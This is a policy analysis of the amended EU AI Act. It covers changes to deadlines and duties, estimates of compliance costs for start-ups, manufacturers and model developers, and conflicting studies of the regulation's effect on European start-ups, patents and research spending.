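Under the amendment, the system remains a high-risk safety component because its purpose is still to prevent injuries, but the manufacturer's duties will now come from the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add requirements to that regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, documentation, logs, oversight, accuracy, quality management, monitoring and incident reports. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. The manufacturer will therefore still have to collect pictures of gloved hands, but it gets an extra year and can deal with one law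 and one assessment instead of two.

The AI Act's fines no longer apply to AI in machinery. Member states will set the penalties instead, under machinery law. The amendment also does not require the Commission to copy the AI Act's duties for deployers into machinery law, so those duties may disappear for the factory, although workplace-safety law still protects the people at the press.

In return, the manufacturer has to wait for rules that the Commission has not yet written and that Parliament or the Council can still block. Until separate machinery standards exist, it can use the AI Act's standards to show that the vision system complies, if they are ready in time.

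The final text gives the same treatment only to machinery, although Parliament had wanted it for all the listed product laws. Linklaters reports that negotiators considered medical devices and toys but left them out. For these products, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing law already protects people equally well, and it can then limit the matching duties in the AI Act. Until then, a maker of diagnostic software can't tell how much duplication will remain.

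### Help for smaller companies

The amendment extends several of the AI Act's allowances for small and medium-sized companies to "small mid-caps". A 2025 Commission recommendation defines these as companies that are too big to count as small or medium-sized but have fewer than 750 employees and either at most €150 million in turnover or at most €129 million in assets. They may use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and outside assessors must accept it. For most breaches, though not for banned practices, they also get the lower fine ceiling that small companies already had. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million that violates the duties for high-risk systems risks a fine of up to €3 million instead of €15 million.

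Small and medium-sized companies may also simplify parts of their quality management system, which the 2024 text allowed only for the smallest firms. They lose this option if they have a "partner enterprise", normally another company that owns at least a quarter of them. A large industrial shareholder counts as a partner, but an ordinary venture capital fund usually doesn't. This condition fits poorly with Europe's wish for established companies to invest more in start-ups. Mistral, with about 1,000 employees, is too big for any of these concessions.

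Another change helps companies that turn someone else's AI system into a high-risk product. The original provider has to supply documentation, explain known weaknesses and give access for testing, and authorities can now fine it for refusing. It can avoid this duty by stating clearly that customers may not use its system in this way. Large providers may well say so in their standard terms.

The amendment gives companies a clearer legal basis for testing AI for discrimination, one of the few changes that both developers and job applicants should welcome. To check whether hiring software disadvantages an ethnic minority, a developer may need data on ethnic origin, which the GDPR protects especially strictly. The amendment permits the use of such data to detect and correct bias in any kind of AI, but only where strictly necessary and under tight safeguards. The Commission had proposed a looser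 standard of necessity, according to Cuatrecasas.

Each member state now has until 2 August 2027, a year longer than before, to open a regulatory sandbox for trying out AI. A start-up that joins on that date will have four months before the hiring and credit rules apply, so the sandbox delay takes up much of the extra time companies were given to comply. The AI Office may also open a sandbox for the systems it supervises. Companies get more freedom to test products in real conditions outside the sandboxes. For instance, makers of AI for medical devices may do so under the Act's safeguards, and member states may allow similar tests of machinery.

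### Stronger supervision and a new ban

The AI Office is now the sole supervisor of AI systems that companies build on their own group's general-purpose models, with exceptions for areas such as border control and regulated products. It also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. In these cases it can inspect offices, copy records, demand access to a system and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. This strengthens enforcement against the largest companies but spares them from dealing with a separate supervisor in every country.

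Parliament and the Council also added a ban that the Commission had not proposed. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links it to a scandal involving Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may sell AI made to produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers general image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. European companies that provide image generators therefore have a new duty, and breaching it carries the heaviest fines in the Act. Users violate the ban only if they set out to make such material.

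### What applies now and what comes next

| Date | What starts to apply | Effect of the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original eight bans; the duty to promote staff's understanding of AI | Bans unchanged; staff duty weaker |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models | No delay |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to investigate and fine model providers; most transparency duties | No delay |
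| 2 December 2026 | The ban on sexual deepfake tools; machine-readable marks for output from generators that were on the market before August 2026 | New ban; four extra months for the marks |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models from before August 2025; at least one sandbox per country | No delay for models; one year for sandboxes |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in the eight areas | 16 months later |
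| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, including the new requirements in machinery law | 12 months later |

The amendment rolled back almost nothing that was already in force, although the information page *Digital Omnibus on AI* says it rolled back nothing at all. The exception is that companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI sufficiently well, but only have to take measures to support this.

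The duties for general-purpose models matter most for any claim about developing AI in the narrow sense, and they are as strict as they were in May. Since August the European Commission can also enforce them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists the AI Office's powers, which include commissioning independent evaluations of a model with access to its source code. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code of practice for general-purpose models. Meta has not, and X signed only the chapter on safety and security, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* reports. In August the Commission also opened a channel where companies that build on these models can report providers that break the rules.

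The July 2025 letter asked for a two-year pause. The amendment delayed the rules for high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months and did not delay those for general-purpose models. It therefore does very little for ASML's investment in Mistral and more for the industrial companies that signed the May 2026 article.

### The chief executives' demands

The seven chief executives published their article two days before the deal. The Commission had proposed the delay in November, and Parliament and the Council had set out their positions in March, so the article can't have prompted most of the changes. It may have added some pressure in the dispute over product laws.

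| Demand of 5 May 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| "Agile guardrails" instead of detailed requirements | Partly met: simpler paperwork for smaller companies, but most detailed duties remain |
| No regulation ahead of innovation | Partly met: later deadlines for high-risk systems, none for new general-purpose models |
| Industrial AI without overlapping rules | Largely met for machinery; other products have to wait for the Commission |
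| Freedom to settle data sharing by contract; protection of intellectual property | Left to the separate proposal on data law |
| Looser merger rules | Outside the amendment |
| More private capital and support for flagship projects | Outside the amendment |
| Use of trusted technology; closer links between civilian and military innovation | Outside the amendment |
| Skills and mobility of workers | Outside the amendment |
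| A common industrial and trade strategy | Outside the amendment |
| A permanent forum with political leaders | Met by other means: the companies' lobby group has direct access to von der Leyen |

The amendment met only some of the demands that a change to the AI Act could have met. Critics who called the high-risk duties too strict in May can still say so about hiring software, because its developers will have to do nearly the same work, only later. The complaint that two laws regulate the same machine is now much weaker. A similar complaint about medical devices is still fair, at least until the Commission decides which duties to drop.

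### Too little for business, too much for rights groups

In Parliament's statement on the deal, one of its two lead negotiators, the Swedish conservative Arba Kokalari, said the amendment made the rules more workable and removed overlaps. The other, the Irish liberal Michael McNamara, emphasised the ban on "nudification" apps. Linklaters welcomed the delay and the machinery arrangement but thought the original proposals made only "modest simplifications", which the negotiations then watered down. Roland Busch of Siemens was also dissatisfied.

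Other companies are dissatisfied with the EU's wider effort to simplify its laws. The Commission has proposed around a dozen omnibus bills since February 2025, on subjects from farming to chemicals. Politico spoke to 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies, which found the process too slow, costly and complicated (Stan, 2026, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*). Richard Longden of the chemicals company INEOS said the EU is "hardwired" to create rules and bad at removing them. Martynas Barysas of BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, complained that efforts to cut burdens were "drowning in the inertia" of talks among officials. These remarks are better evidence of impatience with Brussels than of anything wrong with the AI amendment, which became law about eight months after the Commission proposed it, quickly by EU standards.

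Digital-rights groups think the simplification goes too far, Stan also reports. The delay leaves people without the Act's protection against faulty high-risk systems for another 12 to 16 months, and the exemption for existing products can extend that period for years. The groups had less success than industry on the deadlines, but they won some other points. The Commission had wanted to let companies skip registering a system in the EU database if they judge that it is not high-risk after all. The final law keeps this duty in a shorter form, so outsiders can at least see which companies have made that judgement. Parliament also saved the duty on staff training, which the Commission had wanted to drop.

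Business and rights groups can both be right in their objections. Industry wanted fewer requirements but mostly got more time, and rights groups object to that delay because they wanted the requirements to start on schedule.

### The proposal on data and privacy law

The second omnibus bill, which matters more for Siemens's complaints about data, is not yet law. It would amend the GDPR and the rules on online tracking, among other laws. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. The position keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow, and clarifies the rules for pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating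 stance* reports that the position also aims to make AI training easier. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), on the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org, adds that it would protect trade secrets, one of Siemens's demands.

Helen McEntee, the Irish minister whose government chaired the talks, said the text would simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy". But the Swedish business confederation, Svenskt Näringsliv, complains in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council is backing away from simplifying the GDPR. The privacy group noyb objected to the plans for AI training and, in *KI* (2026), accused the member states of planning a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. It was responding to a leaked Irish draft that, in its view, put AI companies' profits before fundamental rights. Trade unions are also concerned. Uber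 drivers have used the GDPR's right of access to defend their rights at work, and a study by the European Trade Union Institute concludes that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data protection, according to netzpolitik.org's page *Digitaler Omnibus*.

Members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy, which noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analysed in October. Parliament has to settle its position before it can negotiate a final text with the Council, and the bill was still pending in mid-November. Until it passes, companies must follow the current GDPR and Data Act.

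## What compliance costs a company

No company has yet had to meet the AI Act's full duties for a high-risk system, so every estimate of their cost is a forecast. The most quoted one, about €29,300 per system per year, comes from a study finished in April 2021, the month the Commission proposed the law. Critics and defenders of the Act have since drawn opposite conclusions from it. The study estimates several costs, and which of them a company has to pay depends on its size, its product and the procedures it already follows.

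### One-off and yearly costs

| Duty | When the provider pays | What the cost depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Mostly before the first sale, with later updates | Each system |
| Data checks | Before the first sale and after retraining | Each system |
| Technical documentation | Before the first sale, with later updates | Each system |
| Logging | Once for the software, then for storage | Each system |
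| Human oversight | Mostly once, at the design stage | Each system |
| Accuracy and security tests | Before the first sale and after major changes | Each system |
| Quality management system | Large one-off cost, then upkeep every year | The company |
| Conformity assessment | Before the first sale and after major changes | Each system, though one audit of the company's procedures can serve several |
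| Monitoring and incident reports | Every year after the first sale | Each system, with shared staff |

Compliance costs a company most for its first high-risk product, because it can reuse the procedures it writes for data, tests and complaints on the next one. Tests and paperwork count as compliance costs only if a careful developer would not do them anyway.

### Where the €29,300 comes from

Renda, Arroyo and colleagues calculated the figure for the Commission in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They listed the tasks needed to meet five requirements, estimated how long each would take using the German government's standard tables for measuring red tape, and multiplied that time by an hourly wage of €32.

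| Requirement | Hours | Labour cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86 | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | 37 | €1,190 |
| Information for users | 113 | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 27 | €864 |
| Accuracy, robustness and security | 79 | €2,533 |
| Total | 343 | €10,977 |

They then added €5,000 for security tests, €500 for extra data and €12,800 for a fifth of an employee's working year:

€10,977 + €5,000 + €500 + €12,800 = €29,277

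The wage is the EU average for the information and communication sector. Most experts at a workshop for the study thought it too low for AI specialists. At twice that wage, the total would be about €53,000.

Describing the €29,300 figure as "per system" is misleading, because it applies to a notional system that costs €170,000 to develop. The researchers based this price on the websites of firms that sell custom AI. A system that costs €340,000 counts as two units, with twice the compliance cost. The estimate is therefore a ratio, about 17% of the development cost, and applying €29,300 to every system regardless of size ignores that.

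It is also doubtful that the cost recurs every year. Renda and colleagues call it annual, but they also describe it as covering an application's whole life, and their totals count it only once, in the year of development. Much of the work, such as checking the training data and writing the instructions, is heaviest when a product is new. A provider that budgets €29,300 for every later year may be setting aside too much.

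The figure also assumes the company is not already doing any of the required work. The researchers expected existing good practice to reduce the average to €18,629 by 2025, but that estimate relied on a rough index of how much data each industry uses and an assumed maximum saving of 50%.

### What the figure leaves out

The figure is based on five requirements in a 2020 Commission discussion paper, since the law did not yet exist. The list has no separate item for monitoring after sale. The figure also excludes lawyers' fees, the quality management system, the conformity assessment and the one-off cost of adapting to the law.

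Renda and colleagues estimated the last two separately. An outside assessment of a single AI product would cost €23,000, or €16,800 if the assessor could combine it with an existing product check. But experts told them assessors rarely examine software this way, because nobody can test it exhaustively. Assessors prefer to audit the company's quality management system and review the documents for each product.

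The study's estimate for a company with 100 employees and no such system is a one-off cost of €193,000 to €330,050, including the paperwork for one product, plus €71,400 a year for upkeep. A company that only has to upgrade its system would pay €117,750 to €174,800 at the start. (One table in the study swaps these two column headings.) The numbers come from one expert on medical software at Philips, and six of the eleven people who answered a workshop survey found them the most realistic. About a third of the cost of a new system goes to outside auditors, whom a maker of hiring software does not need.

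For smaller companies, the researchers used a simple formula:

total cost = fixed cost + variable cost × (employees ÷ 100)

The study treated half of the set-up and audit costs as fixed, along with the salary of one full-time person to look after the system. A company with 50 employees would therefore pay €216,000 to €319,000 in its first year, around four fifths of what a company twice its size would pay. This is the study's best support for the founders' complaint that the Act favours large companies.

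Delay may cost more than all of this, but the researchers did not estimate how much. If a year's delay lowers a company's value by a sixth, a start-up otherwise worth €4 million loses about €670,000. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* lists other omissions, including higher prices for consumers, market uncertainty and any benefit from greater trust, which would count in the Act's favour.

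### The dispute of 2021

In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the draft law, used the study to calculate that the Act would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and €31 billion over five years. It also warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000 to make one high-risk product comply.

The researchers objected in September 2021 in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*, published by CEPS, the Brussels think tank that had led the study. The €31 billion estimate applied the 17% to all AI spending, they wrote, although the main duties cover only high-risk systems, which they assumed to be 10% of the total. It also didn't subtract the cost of work that companies do anyway. With both corrections, they estimated the 2025 cost at €347 million to €726 million, or up to about €1.5 billion with outside assessments. They suspected that the €400,000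 came from adding the highest one-off cost of a quality system to a year's upkeep, which would make it a first-year cost for a company with no such system in place.

Ben Mueller, who wrote the think tank's report, had already explained that his figure included a quality management system, which costs hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff called that misleading because most AI companies already have one. The researchers were right about the €31 billion. Mueller had a better case on small companies, since the Commission's reply fits an established medical device maker better than a start-up.

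The disputed numbers still circulate. Voss (2022), the MEP who now complains of weak enforcement, calculated that a cost of €400,000 would take 40% of the profit of an average small or medium-sized company, with €10 million in turnover and a 10% margin. But €10 million is the upper limit for a small business in the 2021 argument, as Tech Monitor reported it, and most of the €400,000 falls in the first year. In later years, upkeep would take about 7% of the profit. An industry article in The Parliament Magazine, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, puts the initial cost for a 50-person company at €320,000 to €600,000. The low end of that estimate is about the same as the high end of the researchers' range for a company of that size.

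### Newer estimates and the savings from the amendment

In April 2026 the Commission estimated the additional cost for some high-risk systems at €23,850 to €40,400. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, says this is the cost per system for products already subject to safety and quality rules, and expects other systems to cost more. The estimate includes determining how the Act classifies a system and adapting existing quality procedures, according to Song (2026), in *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*, a Korean report on an article in the American magazine The National Interest. A company does most of that work once. The report also cites SQ Magazine, a technology publication, for a yearly cost of about €29,300 per system, which is almost certainly the 2021 figure without its original source.

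The amendment gives companies more time but does much less to reduce their costs. According to Eunews (2025), when the Commission proposed it, officials expected the relief for smaller companies, such as simpler technical documentation, to save at least €225 million a year. That saving is between a third and two thirds of what the 2021 study estimated all companies would spend on the five requirements in 2025, even though large companies get none of the relief. Either compliance costs more than the study estimated, or the Commission overestimated the savings.

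The European Commission's larger savings figures also cover data, privacy and cybersecurity law. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that the whole package would save up to €1.34 billion a year and €1.04 billion in one-off costs, for a total of "at least" €5 billion by 2029. The Commission's press article from the same day, *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), puts the total at "up to" €5 billion. The sum assumes that the changes take effect by early 2027, which now looks unlikely for the bill on data and privacy. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) criticises the estimates as simplistic and one-sided, and argues that negative effects could outweigh the savings.

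### The survey of 113 start-ups

Hub France IA's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) presents answers from 113 start-ups in Austria, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. The German initiative appliedAI and AI associations from several countries sent them questionnaires in the autumn of 2022. Fifteen venture capital firms answered a separate questionnaire.

A third of the start-ups placed their main product in the high-risk class, and the organisers thought the true share could be as high as half. The Commission had assumed 5% to 15%. Both figures could be right, because the Commission was counting all AI systems, including the many that companies use for routine tasks, while the survey asked start-ups about their most important product. In that case, the high-risk class would cover a small share of Europe's AI systems but a large share of the main products its start-ups sell.

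Of the 63 start-ups that answered the question about cost, half expected to pay €160,000 to €330,000, and nearly a fifth expected to pay more. The start-ups found data governance and risk management hardest, but thought they could manage record-keeping, human oversight and documentation. A French company with four employees could not give an estimate because nobody there was responsible for quality.

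About half of the start-ups expected the Act to slow their AI development, and roughly 16% expected it to help them. The share considering leaving the EU or giving up AI is 16% in the report's summary but about 12% in its body. The question allowed several answers, and the start-ups gave 142. Eighteen companies would be 16% of 113 start-ups but 13% of 142 answers, which may explain the difference. Whittaker reports in *EU AI Act* that nine of the fifteen investors said they would focus on low-risk systems and two on high-risk ones.

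One company interviewed for the survey was developing software to predict dangerous brain pressure in intensive care. Certification under the EU's medical device law would already cost it €300,000 to €400,000, and it would have to wait about a year for an assessor. The company could not estimate how much the AI Act would add to this, and was seriously considering focusing on its music software instead. Europe could lose a useful product even if the extra cost later turned out to be small.

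The survey is weak evidence of how common such cases are. The start-ups were not a random sample, and those worried about the law had more reason to answer. By one estimate Europe had about 1,600 AI start-ups in 2019, so the survey reached perhaps one in fourteen. The respondents classified their own products under a draft of the law, which a third of them had not studied beforehand. Of the respondents, 45% thought they made general-purpose AI, which suggests that the draft defined the term too broadly or that they understood it poorly. The survey's organisers also represent the industry. DigitalEurope's *Sandboxing the AI Act* (2023), an industry test of the draft, involved only nine companies, and its numbers are indicative at best.

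Interviews conducted after the law's adoption give a more favorable picture. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) reports that companies broadly welcome the Act as a common standard, but that providers of high-risk systems struggle to get the information they need to comply, especially when they build on open-source models. Such interviews can reveal these problems, but they don't measure what companies have spent.

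### Three companies

The example below applies these estimates to a 15-person start-up with one hiring tool, a large manufacturer with ten high-risk systems in its machines, and a company like Mistral that develops general-purpose models. It treats each high-risk system as one €170,000 unit.

| Company | Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Yearly spending | €1.5 million | Assumed |
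| Start-up | Five requirements | €29,277 a year | Renda and colleagues |
| Start-up | Quality and security procedures, product file | €71,000–129,000 once | Calculated with their formula, without outside audits |
| Start-up | Person in charge of quality | €62,400 a year | Renda and colleagues |
| Manufacturer | Yearly spending | €5 billion, of which €250 million on research | Assumed |
| Manufacturer | Classification and adapted procedures | €23,850–40,400 per system | Commission, as reported by Mills; assumed to be a one-off cost |
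| Manufacturer | Outside assessment | €16,800 per system, once | Renda and colleagues |
| Manufacturer | Five requirements | €29,277 per system per year | Renda and colleagues |
| Model developer | Yearly research spending | €1 billion | Mensch's figure for Mistral |
| Model developer | Compliance team | Five people | Mensch's figure for Mistral |
| Model developer | Cost per team member | €150,000 a year | Assumed |
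| Model developer | Extra model tests and security | €0–10 million a year | Assumed |

For the start-up, the lower estimate for the first year is:

€29,277 + €71,000 + €62,400 ≈ €163,000, or 11% of its spending

| Company | First year | Share of budget | Later years | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up without a quality system | €163,000–220,000 | 11–15% | €92,000 | 6% |
| Start-up with a quality system | €57,000–69,000 | 4–5% | €29,000 | 2% |
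| Manufacturer | €0.7–0.9 million | 0.01–0.02% | €0.3 million | under 0.01% |
| Model developer | €0.8–10.8 million | 0.1–1.1% | €0.8–10.8 million | 0.1–1.1% |

The start-up's cost depends heavily on whether it already has a quality system. The estimate without one is probably somewhat too high, because a full-time quality manager could do some of the work already counted in the €29,277, and the amendment lets small companies simplify the system. But if the start-up spent €510,000 on developing the tool, the first-year cost would rise to between 15% and 19% of its budget under the researchers' method. *The Orphan Line Item*, a blog post by Singh, puts the internal work for a self-assessment at €20,000 to €50,000, which is closer to the estimate for a start-up that already has its procedures in place.

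Compliance costs the manufacturer little relative to its budget. Even if each of its systems cost €1.7 million to develop, complying would cost about €5 million in the first year, or 2% of its research budget. Its duties will now come from machinery law, but the work should be similar.

The estimate for the model developer is the least certain, because half of its inputs are guesses. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) argues that American firms will bear a disproportionate share of the Act's compliance costs, but gives no amount. It counts twelve developers that have probably trained a model above the threshold for systemic risk, seven of them American and one European. For a company with other large businesses, a fine is a bigger financial risk than the cost of compliance. Microsoft's turnover was $281.7 billion in the 2025 financial year, so the maximum fine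 for a model provider, 3% of turnover, would be about $8.5 billion, or 65% of the $13 billion a year it expected from AI.

### Where the cost is heavy

Compliance is most expensive for a small company with a high-risk product, no quality system and little revenue. A company that builds a separate system for each customer may be even worse off, because it has to repeat the documentation and assessment every time. One such German start-up said in the survey that the cost could threaten its existence and that it did not expect customers to pay for it. A start-up whose product is not high-risk, such as a program that sorts invoices, may pay little more than a lawyer's fee for confirming this.

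On direct costs, the founders' complaint therefore has better support than the industrial groups'. Siemens plans to invest €1 billion in industrial AI, and the €5 million in the manufacturer's expensive case would be 0.5% of that. Siemens may have many more than ten high-risk systems, but it would need hundreds of expensive ones before the cost of paperwork could plausibly determine where most of the money goes. If European rules are behind that decision, as Busch says, the reason is more likely to be delay, legal uncertainty or the Data Act's limits on the use of machine data.

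## What studies find about rules, start-ups and investment

Estimates of compliance costs mostly miss delay and legal uncertainty, because companies aren't billed for them. If delay and uncertainty do serious harm, Europe should have fewer new AI companies, fewer patents or less investment than it would have had without the rules. Several researchers have tested this since the Commission proposed the AI Act. Their results conflict, and the most reliable evidence that an EU law discouraged investors concerns the GDPR.

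### The effect of a law that does not yet apply

No company has to meet the duties for high-risk systems before December 2027, so any effect those duties have had so far comes from people anticipating them. A founder who planned to sell hiring software may have switched to another product in 2022 to avoid the paperwork. But the exemption for existing products also gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline. If they do, Europe would see more new products for a few years and fewer afterwards, and a study of only the early years would make the law look good for innovation.

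It is also hard to say when people began to expect the Act. Most studies count from April 2021, when the Commission published its proposal, but the Commission had outlined its approach in a white paper a year earlier, so well-informed investors could have reacted sooner. Many founders must have reacted later, if at all, since a third of the 113 start-ups surveyed in autumn 2022 had not studied the draft before answering.

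The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but they affect so few European companies that one developer's success or failure could reverse the result of a statistical comparison.

### Difference-in-differences and the ChatGPT problem

Researchers usually estimate a law's effect with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Suppose founders started AI companies in these (invented) numbers:

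| | Before the proposal | After the proposal | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 1,000 | 1,200 | 20% |
| United States | 2,000 | 2,800 | 40% |

If European foundings had also grown by 40%, there would have been 1,400, so the method attributes 200 missing companies to the law, a loss of 14%. Comparing absolute numbers instead gives a shortfall of 600, because the United States added 800 companies and the EU only 200. Percentages usually make more sense when one region started out much larger, but the choice affects the result, so it helps to check which measure a study uses.

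The calculation assumes that the EU would have followed the American trend without the law. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 makes that doubtful. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) found that once generative AI had spread, start-up formation was 20% higher in industries more exposed to it than in less exposed ones. The boost may have been larger in the United States than in Europe, because the leading developers and most investors with enough money to back their imitators were American. If 400 of the 2,800 American companies in the example exist only because of this boom, American growth would have been 20% without it, the same as in Europe, and the estimated effect of the law disappears.

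European AI companies raised a record $21.8 billion in venture capital in 2025, up 58% on the year before, according to Dealroom's *State of AI in Europe* (2026). Funding did not collapse, but it might have grown faster without the AI Act, so Europe's totals are also a poor guide to the Act's effect.

### Start-up foundings since April 2021

The most direct test of Fouquet's worry about entrepreneurs is a university thesis on more than 55,000 AI start-ups listed in Crunchbase, a commercial database of young companies. It uses a difference-in-differences method to compare start-up foundings in the EU with those in the United States from 2005 to 2023. After the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the number of new AI start-ups in the EU fell significantly relative to the number in the United States. The result held in several further checks, including some that accounted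 for the rest of the world.

The study has a large sample and measures the right outcome, but its comparison is unsuitable. The years after the proposal include ChatGPT's first year and the end of the pandemic, when Americans were founding companies of all kinds at an unusually high rate. One would expect these events to lower Europe's relative position even if the EU had proposed nothing.

The same analysis found only a slight and temporary effect of the GDPR. That is odd, because the GDPR was in force, applied to nearly every company and came with large fines, while the AI Act was still a draft. It seems more likely that part of the effect estimated for the AI Act comes from something else that happened after 2021 than that founders feared the draft more.

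Delays in Crunchbase's records may also make the fall look larger than it is. Young companies often enter such databases only when they raise money or attract press coverage, so the most recent years are always incomplete. European start-ups tend to raise less money, and if they also enter the database later than American ones, the latest years will show a European decline that partly disappears as the missing companies are added. A fall that began in 2021 and was steeper for hiring and credit software than for games would be much clearer evidence of the Act's effect.

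### AI adoption in France and Britain

*AI in Business* (Ion, 2025), a master's thesis at Central European University, compared AI adoption by companies in France, which is subject to the AI Act, and Britain, which has no such law. It found that adoption was on average 35 percentage points lower where a policy existed.

Such a large effect is hard to believe. Ion cites British official statistics that put the share of businesses using AI at 15% in September 2024, so a loss of 35 percentage points would be more than twice the British rate. Surveys define "using AI" very differently, which may explain such a large number. None of the Act's duties applied until February 2025. Because the study compares only two countries, it also can't separate the law's effect from the effects of anything else that changed in France or Britain at the time. Ion urges caution about the result and recommends further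 analysis in later years.

### AI in healthcare

Many medical AI products will count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, so healthcare is a sensible place to look for early damage. *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) used six years of data to compare AI device approvals, new patent filings, and venture capital for healthcare start-ups and smaller companies before and after the Act's announcement. Its sources included the American regulator FDA, a register of health AI products, the OECD and the World Intellectual Property Organization's patent database.

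They found no sustained, statistically significant change except in the OECD data, where the averages for EU and non-EU countries differed. That difference does not show that the Act caused anything, because the two groups may already have differed before the announcement.

The result is evidence against the fear that announcing the AI Act would be enough to stop medical AI from reaching the market. But medical devices take years to develop, so most products approved in 2022 or 2023 were already in development when the proposal was published. The EU's stricter Medical Device Regulation also began to apply in May 2021, a month after the Commission proposed the AI Act, so either law could have caused a fall in approvals. Approvals did not fall despite both, which makes the result a little more reassuring, though a moderate loss would be hard to detect with only a few dozen approvals a year.

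### Research spending and the 2% figure

In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a London School of Economics discussion paper, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) give the boldest defence of EU rules. They studied the GDPR, the AI Act and the Green Deal (the EU's climate programme) and concluded that none suppressed innovation. Their best-known result is that strict regulation accounts for only about 2% of the gap between the EU and the United States in research intensity (R&D spending as a share of GDP).

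They obtained this figure from 33 countries over the 19 years from 2005 to 2023. They estimated how research intensity varies with six characteristics of a country, and then calculated how much of the transatlantic gap each characteristic explains:

| Factor | Share of the gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmented capital markets | 51% | 42.6 to 59.4% |
| Mix of industries | 48% | 39.5 to 56.5% |
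| Public research spending | 34% | 26.1 to 41.9% |
| Depth of venture capital | 12% | 5.8 to 18.2% |
| Integration of the market | 8% | 2.1 to 13.9% |
| Strictness of regulation | 1.7% | −4.0 to 9.7% |

The shares add up to about 155% because the factors overlap, so the 2% is not part of a total of 100%. The confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from a small benefit to almost a tenth of the gap.

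The figure is very weak evidence about the AI Act. Tomić and Dragičević measured strictness with the OECD's index of product-market regulation, which covers barriers to competition such as licences and state ownership. The index does not include the AI Act, and the data end before the Act became law. The method may also understate the role of regulation in general. If rules discourage venture capital, the calculation counts the resulting damage under venture capital instead of regulation, and national rules are a large part of why capital markets remain fragmented.

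The paper is less convincing on the trend. Tomić and Dragičević write that the gap in research intensity widened steadily, from 0.82 percentage points of GDP in 2005 to 1.40 in 2023, without speeding up when the EU adopted a new law. Their own averages show a different pattern:

| Period | EU | United States | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–17 | 1.98% | 2.78% | 0.80 points |
| 2018–20 | 2.13% | 3.21% | 1.08 points |
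| 2021–23 | 2.22% | 3.55% | 1.33 points |

The gap was no wider in 2015–17 than in 2005, so nearly all of the widening came afterwards, in the years when the GDPR took effect and the Commission proposed the AI Act. The figures do not support the claim that nothing changed around those dates, but the timing does not show that the laws caused the widening. EU research spending kept rising, and American technology companies increased theirs enormously.

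### Patents before and after the proposal

Tomić and Dragičević also counted applications to the European Patent Office for core AI technologies such as neural networks. They compared 2021 with the average for 2016 to 2020:

| Applicants from | Growth in AI patents |
|---|---|
| EU | 97.9% |
| United States | 78.6% |
| Rest of the world | 102.3% |

The EU did better than the United States and slightly worse than everyone else. In a related comparison, AI patents grew by 87% in the EU and 51% in Britain, which counts against the idea that the proposal quickly put Europeans at a disadvantage.

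However, the test covers only one year after the proposal, 2021, and the proposal came in April of that year. Most inventions in those applications predate the proposal. Comparing one year with the average of the previous five also guarantees a large increase in any fast-growing field. Patents growing at a steady 28% a year would show a rise of about 98% without any policy.

For a stricter test, the study used a *synthetic control*, an artificial comparison country mixed from real ones. For AI, the mixture that best matched the EU before 2021 was half American, with smaller parts of Britain, South Korea and Switzerland. AI's share of patents was then 3.8 percentage points higher in the real EU than in the synthetic one. To check whether this could be chance, the researchers repeated the test as if each of eleven other countries had received the law, and ranked the results. The EU came seventh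 of twelve, well within the range of chance. With only twelve places in the ranking, even first place would correspond to a probability of 1 in 12, or about 8%, so the test could not have met the usual 5% standard whatever the Act's effect.

Tomić and Dragičević acknowledge that the EU promoted AI with public money while it was writing the AI Act, and that the spending and the regulation moved together too closely for the data to separate their effects. They therefore interpret the patent growth as the result of the whole package. Patents could still have grown if the law did harm but the subsidies helped more.

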